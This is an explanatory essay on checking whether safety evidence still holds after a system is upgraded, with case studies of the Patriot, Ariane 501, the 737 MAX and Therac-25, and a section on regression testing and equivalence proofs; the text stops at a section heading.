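# Verifying the safety of systems that are upgraded after testing

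## What a safety test covers and what an upgrade changes

Safety testing gathers evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in its intended use. Aircraft, missiles, reactors, medical devices, cars and AI models all go through some form of it. Most of these systems change after testing. A manufacturer fits a stronger engine, lets a controller act over a wider range, replaces the software, connects an AI model to new tools or allows it to work for longer without a person watching. After each change, the existing test results are for an earlier version of the system, and someone has to decide which of them still apply.

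Some test results nearly always still hold after an upgrade. New seat covers, for example, do not require retesting an aircraft's engines. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, by Sheehy and Reed, engineers at the web content delivery company Akamai, begins with a software change whose author had noted "Minor change, no review needed". Shortly after it went live, it triggered a major outage. Sheehy and Reed also reject as "complete nonsense" the idea that a change of settings deserves less care than a change of code, since both alter what the system does.

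### The version, the envelope and the assumptions

A version is one exact configuration of a system. For a machine, that means its parts and software. For an AI model, a program that learned its behaviour from data, it means the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), settings, standing instructions, permissions and the tools the model can call. The operating envelope is the range of conditions and uses for which engineers designed and tested the system, such as speeds, temperatures, kinds of user and kinds of request. The result of a test also depends on assumptions that the test did not check, for instance that mechanics replace worn parts on time, or that a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. A test result holds for that version, inside that envelope, while the assumptions are true, and an upgrade can change any of the three.

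The US National Academies' report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state which properties it covers, the level of dependability and the environment it assumes. According to NASA's engineering handbook, engineers verify a design once, however many copies are made, but only "as long as the design doesn't change". For parts reused from another project, NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization* accepts the old evidence only where records show that the requirements and environments are equivalent, and it calls for a new qualification where the new environment is more extreme.

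*Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (National Research Council, 2006), a study of weapons that the US Defense Department buys in stages, explains why it helps to test a system at the edge of its operating envelope. Engineers who have measured performance in the hardest conditions can estimate performance in milder ones by interpolation, whereas tests in mild conditions would leave them to extrapolate. If an upgrade expands the operating envelope, engineers have to extrapolate from the old measurements to the new conditions.

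With AI systems, it is hard to tell which version is in use, because one name can cover several versions in succession. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered identifiers and seven publish safety measurements, but none publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the system answering a request is the one in the safety document. One DeepSeek identifier stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A single rater scored the companies from public material, and they may keep better records internally.

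An upgrade can change a system's behaviour even if the model's weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that take part in their own improvement, notes that stored memory, rules for using tools and workflows can all have this effect. It therefore recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that users will get. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats. The paper concludes that a test of the bare model cannot certify the complete system, which includes the scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

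To see what an upgrade did, testers also need a baseline, the earlier version they compare with the new one. In a staged programme, each stage becomes the baseline for the next, as the National Research Council recommends. Unlike a prototype, this baseline has a record of use in the field.

### Building it right and building the right thing

Safety tests check a system against requirements, and many of these come from a hazard analysis. This is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with the severity and likelihood of each. For example, a firm might hire out electric bicycles whose motors cut out at 25 km/h. Its engineers would list "rider cannot stop in time" as a hazard, judge how severe and how likely it is, and require the brakes to stop the bicycle from 25 km/h within a set distance.

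Verification checks that the bicycle meets this requirement, while validation checks that the requirement was right for the bicycle's riders and streets. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's well-known 1984 wording, which summarizes verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?"

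Now suppose the firm raises the motor's limit to 35 km/h and leaves the brakes unchanged. The old verification test still passes, because the brakes still stop the bicycle from 25 km/h within the set distance. But stopping from 35 km/h means the brakes must absorb about twice the energy (35² ÷ 25² = 1.96), and rerunning all the old tests would not show whether they can.

An assurance case, also called a safety case, should expose such a gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, ties its definition to "a given application in a given environment" and builds the case from claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. In the bicycle's case, the claim is that riders can stop in time, the evidence is the brake test, and the argument linking them assumes a top speed of 25 km/h. That assumption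 no longer holds after the upgrade, so the brake test result, though still accurate, no longer supports the claim.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats the links between findings as the main problem in judging AI systems. Two sound findings can fail to support a conclusion together because the system, the population, the conditions, the outcome or the period changed between them. For example, sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucination (invented facts or sources) because the tools were designed to retrieve documents to draw on before answering. The tools did retrieve documents, but a later evaluation still measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

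### Capability steps and exposure steps

Raising the bicycle's speed limit is a capability step, a change that lets the system do more. Giving an autopilot more control authority, giving an AI model a new tool and letting a system work unattended for longer are also capability steps. An exposure step leaves the system unchanged but puts it in front of more users, in more places or in use for more hours. If the firm had kept the limit at 25 km/h and opened a branch in a hilly city, the bicycles would be the same, but their brakes would be used on long, wet descents, where nobody had tested them.

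An exposure step can reveal faults that testing missed, even though the engineers have altered nothing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes how this happens in large software systems. When use of an application jumps, components that had run for months without trouble start to fail, perhaps because a new customer's account holds a combination of values that had never come up. Greater use also makes rare faults more likely to appear. A fault that occurs once in a million rides has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 rides, but a firm that sells five million rides a year should expect it about five times a year.

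One release often contains both kinds of step. The firm may open in the hilly city with the 35 km/h bicycle. An AI company may let a model run programs and offer it to all its customers on the same day. If bicycle accidents then rise, the baseline does little to show which change was responsible, because nobody has observed the faster bicycle on flat streets or the slower one on hills.

### Why one addition can need a thousand tests

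NIST uses the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold, italic and underline. Each is on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations (fewer in practice, since some, like subscript and superscript, exclude each other). Adding an eleventh effect, such as highlighting, doubles the total to 2,048. The 1,024 new combinations are the old ones with highlighting turned on, and a tester who tries highlighting once, on plain text, has covered one of them. Even the old combinations are safe only if the new feature does nothing while it is off, which is also an assumption.

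Real systems have many more switches. Linux has over 12,000 configuration options, according to *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019). NIST gives the example of a phone application with 172,800 possible configurations. Testing each one for fifteen minutes would take one tester about 24 years, and adding one more on/off option would double that.

At least for ordinary software, testing takes less work than the count suggests, because most failures depend on only one or two conditions. In a NASA database system that NIST studied, 67% of the failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. For the ten text effects, 13 well-chosen tests are enough to include every possible combination of settings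 for any three effects. *GenTree* (2021) found that for "id", a small program that also has ten on/off options, 10 of the 1,024 configurations were enough to cover 150 lines of code.

These savings are possible only if someone can list the features and their settings and knows the right output for every test. NIST gathered its evidence from browsers, servers, medical devices and similar systems. A language model takes free text instead of ten switches, and often there is no single right answer. We can't tell from the NIST data whether its failures also involve at most six factors.

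### Three ways an upgrade causes harm

An upgrade can break something that worked in an earlier version, which engineers call a regression. For example, after the bicycle's software update, the motor might keep pushing for a second after the rider brakes, when it used to cut out at once. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, found that later versions of the F-35 fighter's software often destabilised functions that earlier versions had already brought into service. Rerunning the old tests can reveal a regression. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two successive versions of an AI system choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. Some of these changes will be improvements rather than regressions, so the figure only helps reviewers decide where to look. It also doesn't count answers whose content got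 worse while the type of outcome stayed the same.

An upgrade can also cause harm through new behaviour that nobody tested. The faster bicycle may wobble at 30 km/h, a speed no earlier model reached under power. The old tests won't detect this because none of them covers that speed, and there is no baseline to compare it with. Similarly, a text-only AI model that gains the ability to run programs can delete files, which tests of its written answers don't cover. In both cases, engineers have to add the new hazards to the hazard analysis before they can write the tests.

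A hazard is hardest to notice when the system behaves as before but new conditions make that behaviour dangerous. Brakes that work well on flat streets can overheat on a long descent. Suppose an AI model invents a legal citation in one answer out of a hundred. This is a nuisance while a lawyer reads every draft, but once the firm lets the system file documents on its own, the same error rate puts false citations before a court. A comparison of the old and new versions would correctly show no change in the model. But the hazard analysis was based on a lawyer checking every draft, so its severity rating for an invented citation is now too low.

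### When upgrades outpace the checks

Checking for all of this takes time. If a maker releases upgrades faster than testers can examine them, unchecked changes accumulate, and their design errors stay hidden until ordinary use exposes them. Test results can also be out of date when they arrive, as when testers finish with version 5 after users have moved to version 7. Failures become harder to trace as well, because any one of the unchecked changes, or any combination of them, could be the cause. Three unchecked changes give seven possible causes, and ten give 1,023.

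In the F-35 programme, for example, managers planned to deliver new software in six-month increments, but DOT&E judged that the process could not keep pace with the scheduled capabilities and was producing poor software full of deficiencies. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing one version because of stability problems, missing capability and deficiencies they had discovered, DOT&E later reported. A year on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, the office still saw "no improvement" in the timelines for developing and testing software. Poor software caused these delays as much as slow testing did, so the case is better evidence that the two problems worsen each other than of how often testers fall behind.

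A high rate of change need not end this way. Sheehy and Reed mention companies that make tens or even hundreds of changes a day, and they argue that automated checks and gradual release let a firm move faster because its engineers are less afraid of the consequences. The rate of change matters only relative to the capacity to check. Where tests are slow and costly, not every change can be tested fully. The National Research Council considered it unrealistic to run comprehensive operational tests at every stage of a weapon's development, and advised keeping them for major upgrades and relying on component tests in between. Under such a policy, someone has to decide which upgrades are major before the tests, using only a description of the change.

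## How upgraded systems failed after passing their tests

The four accidents below involved a missile defence battery, a space rocket, an airliner and a radiation therapy machine. In each case, the people responsible for deciding whether the old evidence still covered the changed system concluded that it did. Investigators later traced each accident to an assumption that had held for the earlier version but failed after the upgrade. A check, sometimes a simple one, would have revealed each problem.

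### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot missile unit protecting the air base there, did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office (GAO) review for Congress, attributes this to a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer stayed on.

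The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph) in a war in Europe. Crews were to move it often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at one site. The Army later upgraded it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes two phases of this upgrade: new guidance software, first flown in 1986, and more powerful missiles, first flown in 1987.

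In the Gulf War, Patriot batteries met conditions outside both of the original limits. Scuds flew at about Mach 5, and crews kept the batteries in fixed positions, where they ran for longer. The Army knew about the speed and worked on it, and its Patriot Project Office modified the software six times during the conflict. The Army did not work on the longer running times, because officials assumed that crews were not leaving the system on for eight hours or more.

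Running time mattered because of how a Patriot tracks a target. When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later, and the radar then processes only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system accepts it as a Scud. The computer bases its prediction on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, and the fault was in how it calculated that time.

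The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form. It is 0.000110011001100…, with the pattern 0011 repeating for ever, and the computer's registers had room for 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, published in 1992 when he was a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, reconstructed the calculation from GAO's figures:

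1. The program kept 23 binary digits after the point. The stored value was 0.00011001100110011001100, or about 0.0999999046 in decimal.
2. The missing part is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954. Every converted time was therefore too short by one part in 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576.
3. In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
4. The error was then 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.3433 seconds.
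5. At about 2,000 metres per second, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time.

GAO gives the 687 metres but not the speed behind it. The 3,750 mph that it quotes for a Scud is only 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Either distance is far too large. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% of the range gate after eight hours, and project officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the rest follows from the Israeli measurement (the percentages after eight hours are extrapolations):

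| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift as share of range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% (tracking lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Skeel saw that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and the errors almost cancel if both clock readings are too low by the same proportion. For two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, the program would place the first at 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000 and the second at 360,000.6567 instead of 360,001. The calculated interval would be wrong by only about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

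According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because of an earlier improvement. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. At Dhahran the program subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way. In the example, it would compute 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds, and the radar would look for the Scud where it would be a third of a second later.

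GAO's account does not mention the subroutine, and Skeel gives no source beyond "further inquiries". But his version explains how an error of one part in a million could matter, and GAO's does not. If he is right, the old software's error was harmless and an incomplete correction made it deadly, so this was a regression. Testing the subroutine alone would have shown that it worked. To find the fault, programmers had to search the code for every place that converted clock time. This is a simple form of change impact analysis, which means tracing which parts, tests and safety claims a change can affect.

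The Army had a second chance to catch the error when the Israeli data reached the project office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. A simple calculation would have shown that if eight hours cause a 20% shift, 20 hours cause 50%. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

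American crews could not have discovered the drift from their own records, because they had hardly any. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against the portable recorders that the Israelis used because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly.

A test in which a Patriot battery ran for a few days and then tracked a simulated Scud would have revealed the failure. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

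### Ariane 501, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused the inertial reference system that had flown successfully on Ariane 4, with practically the same hardware and software. This system measures the rocket's attitude and movements and passes them to the main computer. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) explains the cause, which the investigators confirmed from memory readouts of the two recovered units and from simulations that reproduced the whole chain of events.

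The failure began with a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on how fast the rocket is moving sideways. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so 36.7 seconds into the sequence the value became too large to convert. The software had no instruction for handling this, so the unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required.

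Ariane 5 carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software on the same data and had stopped about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, its boosters tore away and it destroyed itself. The Board criticised the Ariane programme for habitually planning only for random hardware failures. A backup protects against those, but not against design errors in software that both units run.

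The engineers left out the protection deliberately. They had analysed every conversion that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds could not produce a value large enough to overflow. But the Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The source code also didn't give the reasons for leaving them unprotected, so outside reviewers had little chance of noticing that the decision depended on an assumption.

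Ariane 5 did not need the calculation, which was part of a routine that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while after lift-off so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could restart quickly, which had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The routine would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the failure.

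The supplier tested the unit rigorously, under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but never with a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so it did not require such a test. The Board concluded that feeding simulated acceleration signals into the unit on the ground would have exposed the failure.

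The second opportunity came in simulations of the complete flight, which used many real components but replaced the two reference units with a software model. The original plan included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992. Engineers argued that the units had already qualified on their own, that the test electronics could not produce precise enough signals, that real equipment could not simulate failures, and that the units' 1-millisecond cycle did not match the simulator's 6-millisecond cycle. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision, because a system test should check the whole system for its particular use and losing some precision would have been better than leaving out the component.

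Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4, but the project treated them as evidence that the software was correct in itself. The Board traced this to the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty. It preferred to assume that software is faulty until shown to be correct, and asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive and check each one against the limits on the equipment's use.

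### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

In the Ariane case, engineers kept the same software when they changed the vehicle. Boeing changed a flight-control function while the aircraft was still in development but did not update the safety assessment to reflect the change.

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. It had new engines, and Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA certified the first MAX model in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people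 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

After the second crash, the FAA brought together experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to form the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives the history of MCAS. Boeing first needed MCAS at high speed, so that the aircraft's handling in tightening turns would meet regulations. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too.

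Boeing analysed failures of MCAS using Revision C of its requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Some certification documents that Boeing had given the FAA also still described the earlier, narrower function of MCAS.

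After the change, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, about four times its 0.6-degree limit at high speed, according to the 2019 report on flight 610 by Indonesia's accident investigators.

Boeing had reasons for not changing the assessment. It had determined that high speed was the critical condition, and a given movement of the tail has more effect at high speed. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version was already in use on a military tanker based on the 767. A separate analysis of combined failures already included a worst case, rated catastrophic by Boeing, in which one of the sensors that measure the nose's angle to the airflow was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing therefore did not update that analysis when it introduced MCAS. The reviewers pointed out that focusing on the worst combination can obscure a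 less dramatic failure that is dangerous for another reason, such as false readings from one sensor.

The 737 MAX had the same angle sensors as the previous 737, and the rules for derivative aircraft directed attention to changes and the areas they affected. MCAS relied on the sensors but did not affect them. A false reading could confuse the pilots on the older aircraft, but on the MAX it could also move the tail, because MCAS did not check one sensor against another. The reviewers concluded that adding MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would cope with false angle readings. Boeing had carried those assumptions over without formally validating them.

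Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a fault. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react, and the reviewers found that manufacturers treated these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it a little over one degree in that time. At that rate, a function limited to 0.6 degrees stops by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before the crew has to act. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it can continue for about nine seconds, and the outcome depends on how quickly the pilots respond.

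The reviewers found no studies that justified the four seconds. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots do not know which fault is coming, and experiments had found that they took much longer to recognize a fault and react. Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. It did not adequately consider that the same faulty sensor might set off other warnings and distract the crew from the tail's movement.

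Even a test that Boeing did run used a trim rate that did not match that of MCAS. For a required demonstration with the tail out of position, engineers used a displacement of 0.6 degrees, based on three seconds of movement at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have moved the tail 0.81 degrees.

Redoing the safety assessment for Revision E, and asking what each false input could make MCAS do, could have exposed the hazard. So could a simulator test in which airline pilots faced, without warning, one false angle reading, MCAS at its full low-speed authority and all the resulting alarms. The reviewers noted that no one had designed human-factors tests for MCAS. They had no concerns about the high-speed function in normal operation, so the original design could have passed while the extended one failed.

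### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), lacked the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on the earlier Therac-20. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, remains the standard account.

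The machine could treat patients with electrons directly or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and a filter behind the target spread the dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the machine fired the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this, whatever the software did. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. Much of that software came from the older Therac-6, with some routines from the Therac-20, and years of use seemed to show that it was reliable.

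AECL excluded software errors from its 1983 safety analysis, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It still assigned the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. That figure could cover only hardware faults, but software errors caused the accidents.

In two accidents with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. Experienced operators could do this in less than eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program then missed the correction, and the machine combined the settings of the two modes. Testers who typed slowly never saw the fault. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce it until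 the hospital's physicist told them how fast the operator had typed.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that certain editing sequences blew fuses on the hospital's Therac-20. The hardware interlocks had been preventing the overdose, so users noticed only the blown fuses. The Therac-20's record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, and could not show whether the software was safe alone. AECL could have found out by investigating why the fuses blew. It could also have run the old software on a test machine with the interlocks disconnected and a dose meter in place of the patient, while operators edited at normal working speed.

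A second software fault caused an overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a one-byte variable to signal that it still had to check the turntable, and the set-up routine added one to this variable on each pass. One byte can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

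By then AECL had already modified the machine once, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL claimed that the modification improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000, but later accidents had causes that it did not address. The company's eventual corrective plan again included hardware, including a circuit that could stop the beam independently of the computer.

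### The four cases compared

| | Original design | Upgrade | Evidence relied on | Assumption that broke | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Defence against aircraft up to Mach 2, a few hours per site | Ballistic missiles at Mach 5; new time conversion in some places; days of continuous running | Earlier tests and wartime experience with short runs | Crews restart the computer often; all times have the same rounding error | Search for every time conversion; tracking test after several days of running |
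| Ariane 501, 1996 | Guidance unit for Ariane 4's flight path | Same unit on a rocket with faster sideways acceleration | Ariane 4 flights; tests of the unit alone | Horizontal bias stays below 32,767 | Ground test of the real unit with Ariane 5 flight data |
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | MCAS for high-speed turns, up to 0.6 degrees | Low-speed use, up to 2.5 degrees | Safety assessment of Revision C; carried-over assumptions about pilots | Crews recognise and correct a false activation within four seconds | New assessment of the final revision; simulator trials with a false sensor and all alarms |
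| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | Therac-6 and Therac-20 software, with hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 | Software takes over the work of the interlocks | Years of use of the older machines; a hazard analysis without software errors | Software that has caused no injuries is safe alone | Running the old software with interlocks disconnected; investigating blown fuses |

Rerunning the old tests would have helped only with the Patriot, and only if those tests had included long runs. The Ariane unit still did everything that Ariane 4 required of it. The Therac-25's software faults predated the machine, so comparing its software with the Therac-20's would have found no difference. MCAS at low speed had no earlier version to compare with. These three upgrades therefore needed new tests, which their engineers could have derived by asking which limit, habit or device had made the old system safe.

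A list of failed upgrades can't show how often upgrades fail, because it leaves out the ones that succeeded. Adding the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024 or the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would not change that. Airliners suggest that successful upgrades may be common, since manufacturers modify them constantly and the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That figure counts flights and includes crashes from every cause, so it isn't a failure rate for upgrades.

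Hindsight also makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. Before the launch, Ariane's engineers had to choose among many possible tests without knowing which variable would overflow, and the Inquiry Board acknowledged that their reviews had handled thousands of problems and potential failures. Estimating how often upgrades go wrong would require a record of all upgrades to a kind of system, including those that caused no trouble and those whose faults were found in testing. None of these investigations tried to compile one.

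## Regression testing of programs and learned models

Regression testing means testing a new version with the tests that an earlier version passed, to find out what the upgrade broke. For ordinary programs, engineers can often work out which old tests a change could affect and skip the rest, and they can sometimes prove that two versions behave alike. Neither method works well for AI models, so their developers compare versions statistically and can miss small regressions.

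### Choosing which tests to rerun

The simplest policy is to rerun every old test after every change. But the tests for a large program can take hours or days, and a team may change the code many times a day. Engineers therefore use change impact analysis to select the tests that the change could affect. Software can do much of this for program code, and *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) presents an algorithm for it.

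The motor controller of the hired electric bicycle can serve as an example. Suppose its program has seven steps:

- A. Is the rider braking? If yes, go to B. If no, go to C.
- B. Set motor power to zero and stop.
- C. Is the speed above 25 km/h? If yes, go to D. If no, go to E.
- D. Set motor power to zero and stop.
- E. Is the battery below 10%? If yes, go to F. If no, go to G.
- F. Set motor power equal to the rider's pedal power and stop.
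- G. Set motor power to twice the rider's pedal power and stop.

The engineers have four tests, and they record which steps each one runs. The rider pedals with 100 watts in all of them.

| Test | Conditions | Expected motor power | Steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Braking at 20 km/h, battery 80% | 0 watts | A, B |
| 2 | Not braking, 30 km/h, battery 80% | 0 watts | A, C, D |
| 3 | Not braking, 20 km/h, battery 5% | 100 watts | A, C, E, F |
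| 4 | Not braking, 20 km/h, battery 80% | 200 watts | A, C, E, G |

If a programmer changes step F so that a weak battery supplies only half the rider's power, the engineers need to rerun only test 3. If the programmer instead raises the limit in step C to 35 km/h, they need to rerun tests 2, 3 and 4, which all reach that step. Test 1 ends earlier, at step B, so it runs the same instructions as before and must give the same result.

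Tests 3 and 4 still pass after the limit goes up. Test 2 fails because the motor now delivers 200 watts at 30 km/h. The firm wanted that result, so the test's expected value is out of date. The algorithm cannot distinguish an intended change from a regression, so a person has to decide.

Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm works on control flow graphs, diagrams in which each step of a program is a point and arrows lead to the steps that can follow it. It goes through the old and new graphs together from the start and, wherever an arrow leads to different code in the two, selects every test that followed that arrow in the old version. Rothermel and Harrold proved that, under certain conditions, this selection is safe, meaning that it includes every existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. As with test 1, a test that never reaches changed code must end as it did before,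 provided that the program always gives the same result for the same input and nothing outside the code has changed.

The algorithm may also select tests that cannot fail. If a programmer rewrites "twice the pedal power" in step G as "pedal power plus pedal power", the algorithm selects test 4, although both versions give the same answer.

Safe selection has two larger gaps. First, it chooses only among tests that already exist. If a programmer adds a step that reduces power in freezing weather, and all four tests assume a warm day, the selected tests will pass without running the new step. Second, it does not change the tests it selects. If Skeel's account of the Patriot is right, safe selection would have picked the battery's tracking tests, since they ran the new time-conversion subroutine, but it would not have made those tests last for days.

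It also covers only the program. The algorithm would never select the bicycle's brake test, for example, because raising the speed limit does not change the brakes. A full change impact analysis therefore also has to trace the change through the hazard analysis and the test assumptions.

### Proving that two versions behave alike

The four bicycle tests cover only four of a vast number of combinations of speed, battery level and pedal power. Regression verification aims to cover all of them with a mathematical proof. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) gives the most common definition of what such a proof establishes. Two functions (named pieces of a program) are partially equivalent if they give the same output whenever they receive the same input and both finish. The two forms of step G are partially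 equivalent because p + p = 2p for every pedal power p.

Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that proving two versions of a program equivalent can be easier than proving a program correct. The old version serves as the standard, so nobody has to write down what the program should do. Engineers can also split the problem into smaller ones. For most loops in practice, the fact needed for the proof, that both versions hold the same values at the same stage, is available automatically. However, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

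A tool can split the work by starting with functions that call no others and proving each old one equivalent to its new version. When it moves up to the functions that call them, it replaces both versions of each proven function with the same black box, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so it never has to examine the inside of those functions again. In the talk *Regression Verification*, Strichman reported that a tool for C, built by Godlin, had automatically proved some nontrivial programs equivalent.

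If the firm raises the speed limit, the old and new controllers are no longer equivalent, but engineers can still prove that they give the same power whenever the rider is braking, whenever the speed is 25 km/h or less, and whenever it is above 35 km/h. The hazard analysis can then concentrate on the remaining case, speeds between 25 and 35 km/h with the brakes off.

Partial equivalence also has a serious gap, because it compares outputs only when both versions finish. A new controller that froze every time the rider braked would still be partially equivalent to the old one, so engineers would need a separate proof that the program always finishes in time. Equivalence to an earlier version is only as useful as the evidence that the earlier version was safe. For example, proving that Ariane 5's guidance software matched Ariane 4's would not have prevented the loss of the rocket.

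### What upgrades break in practice

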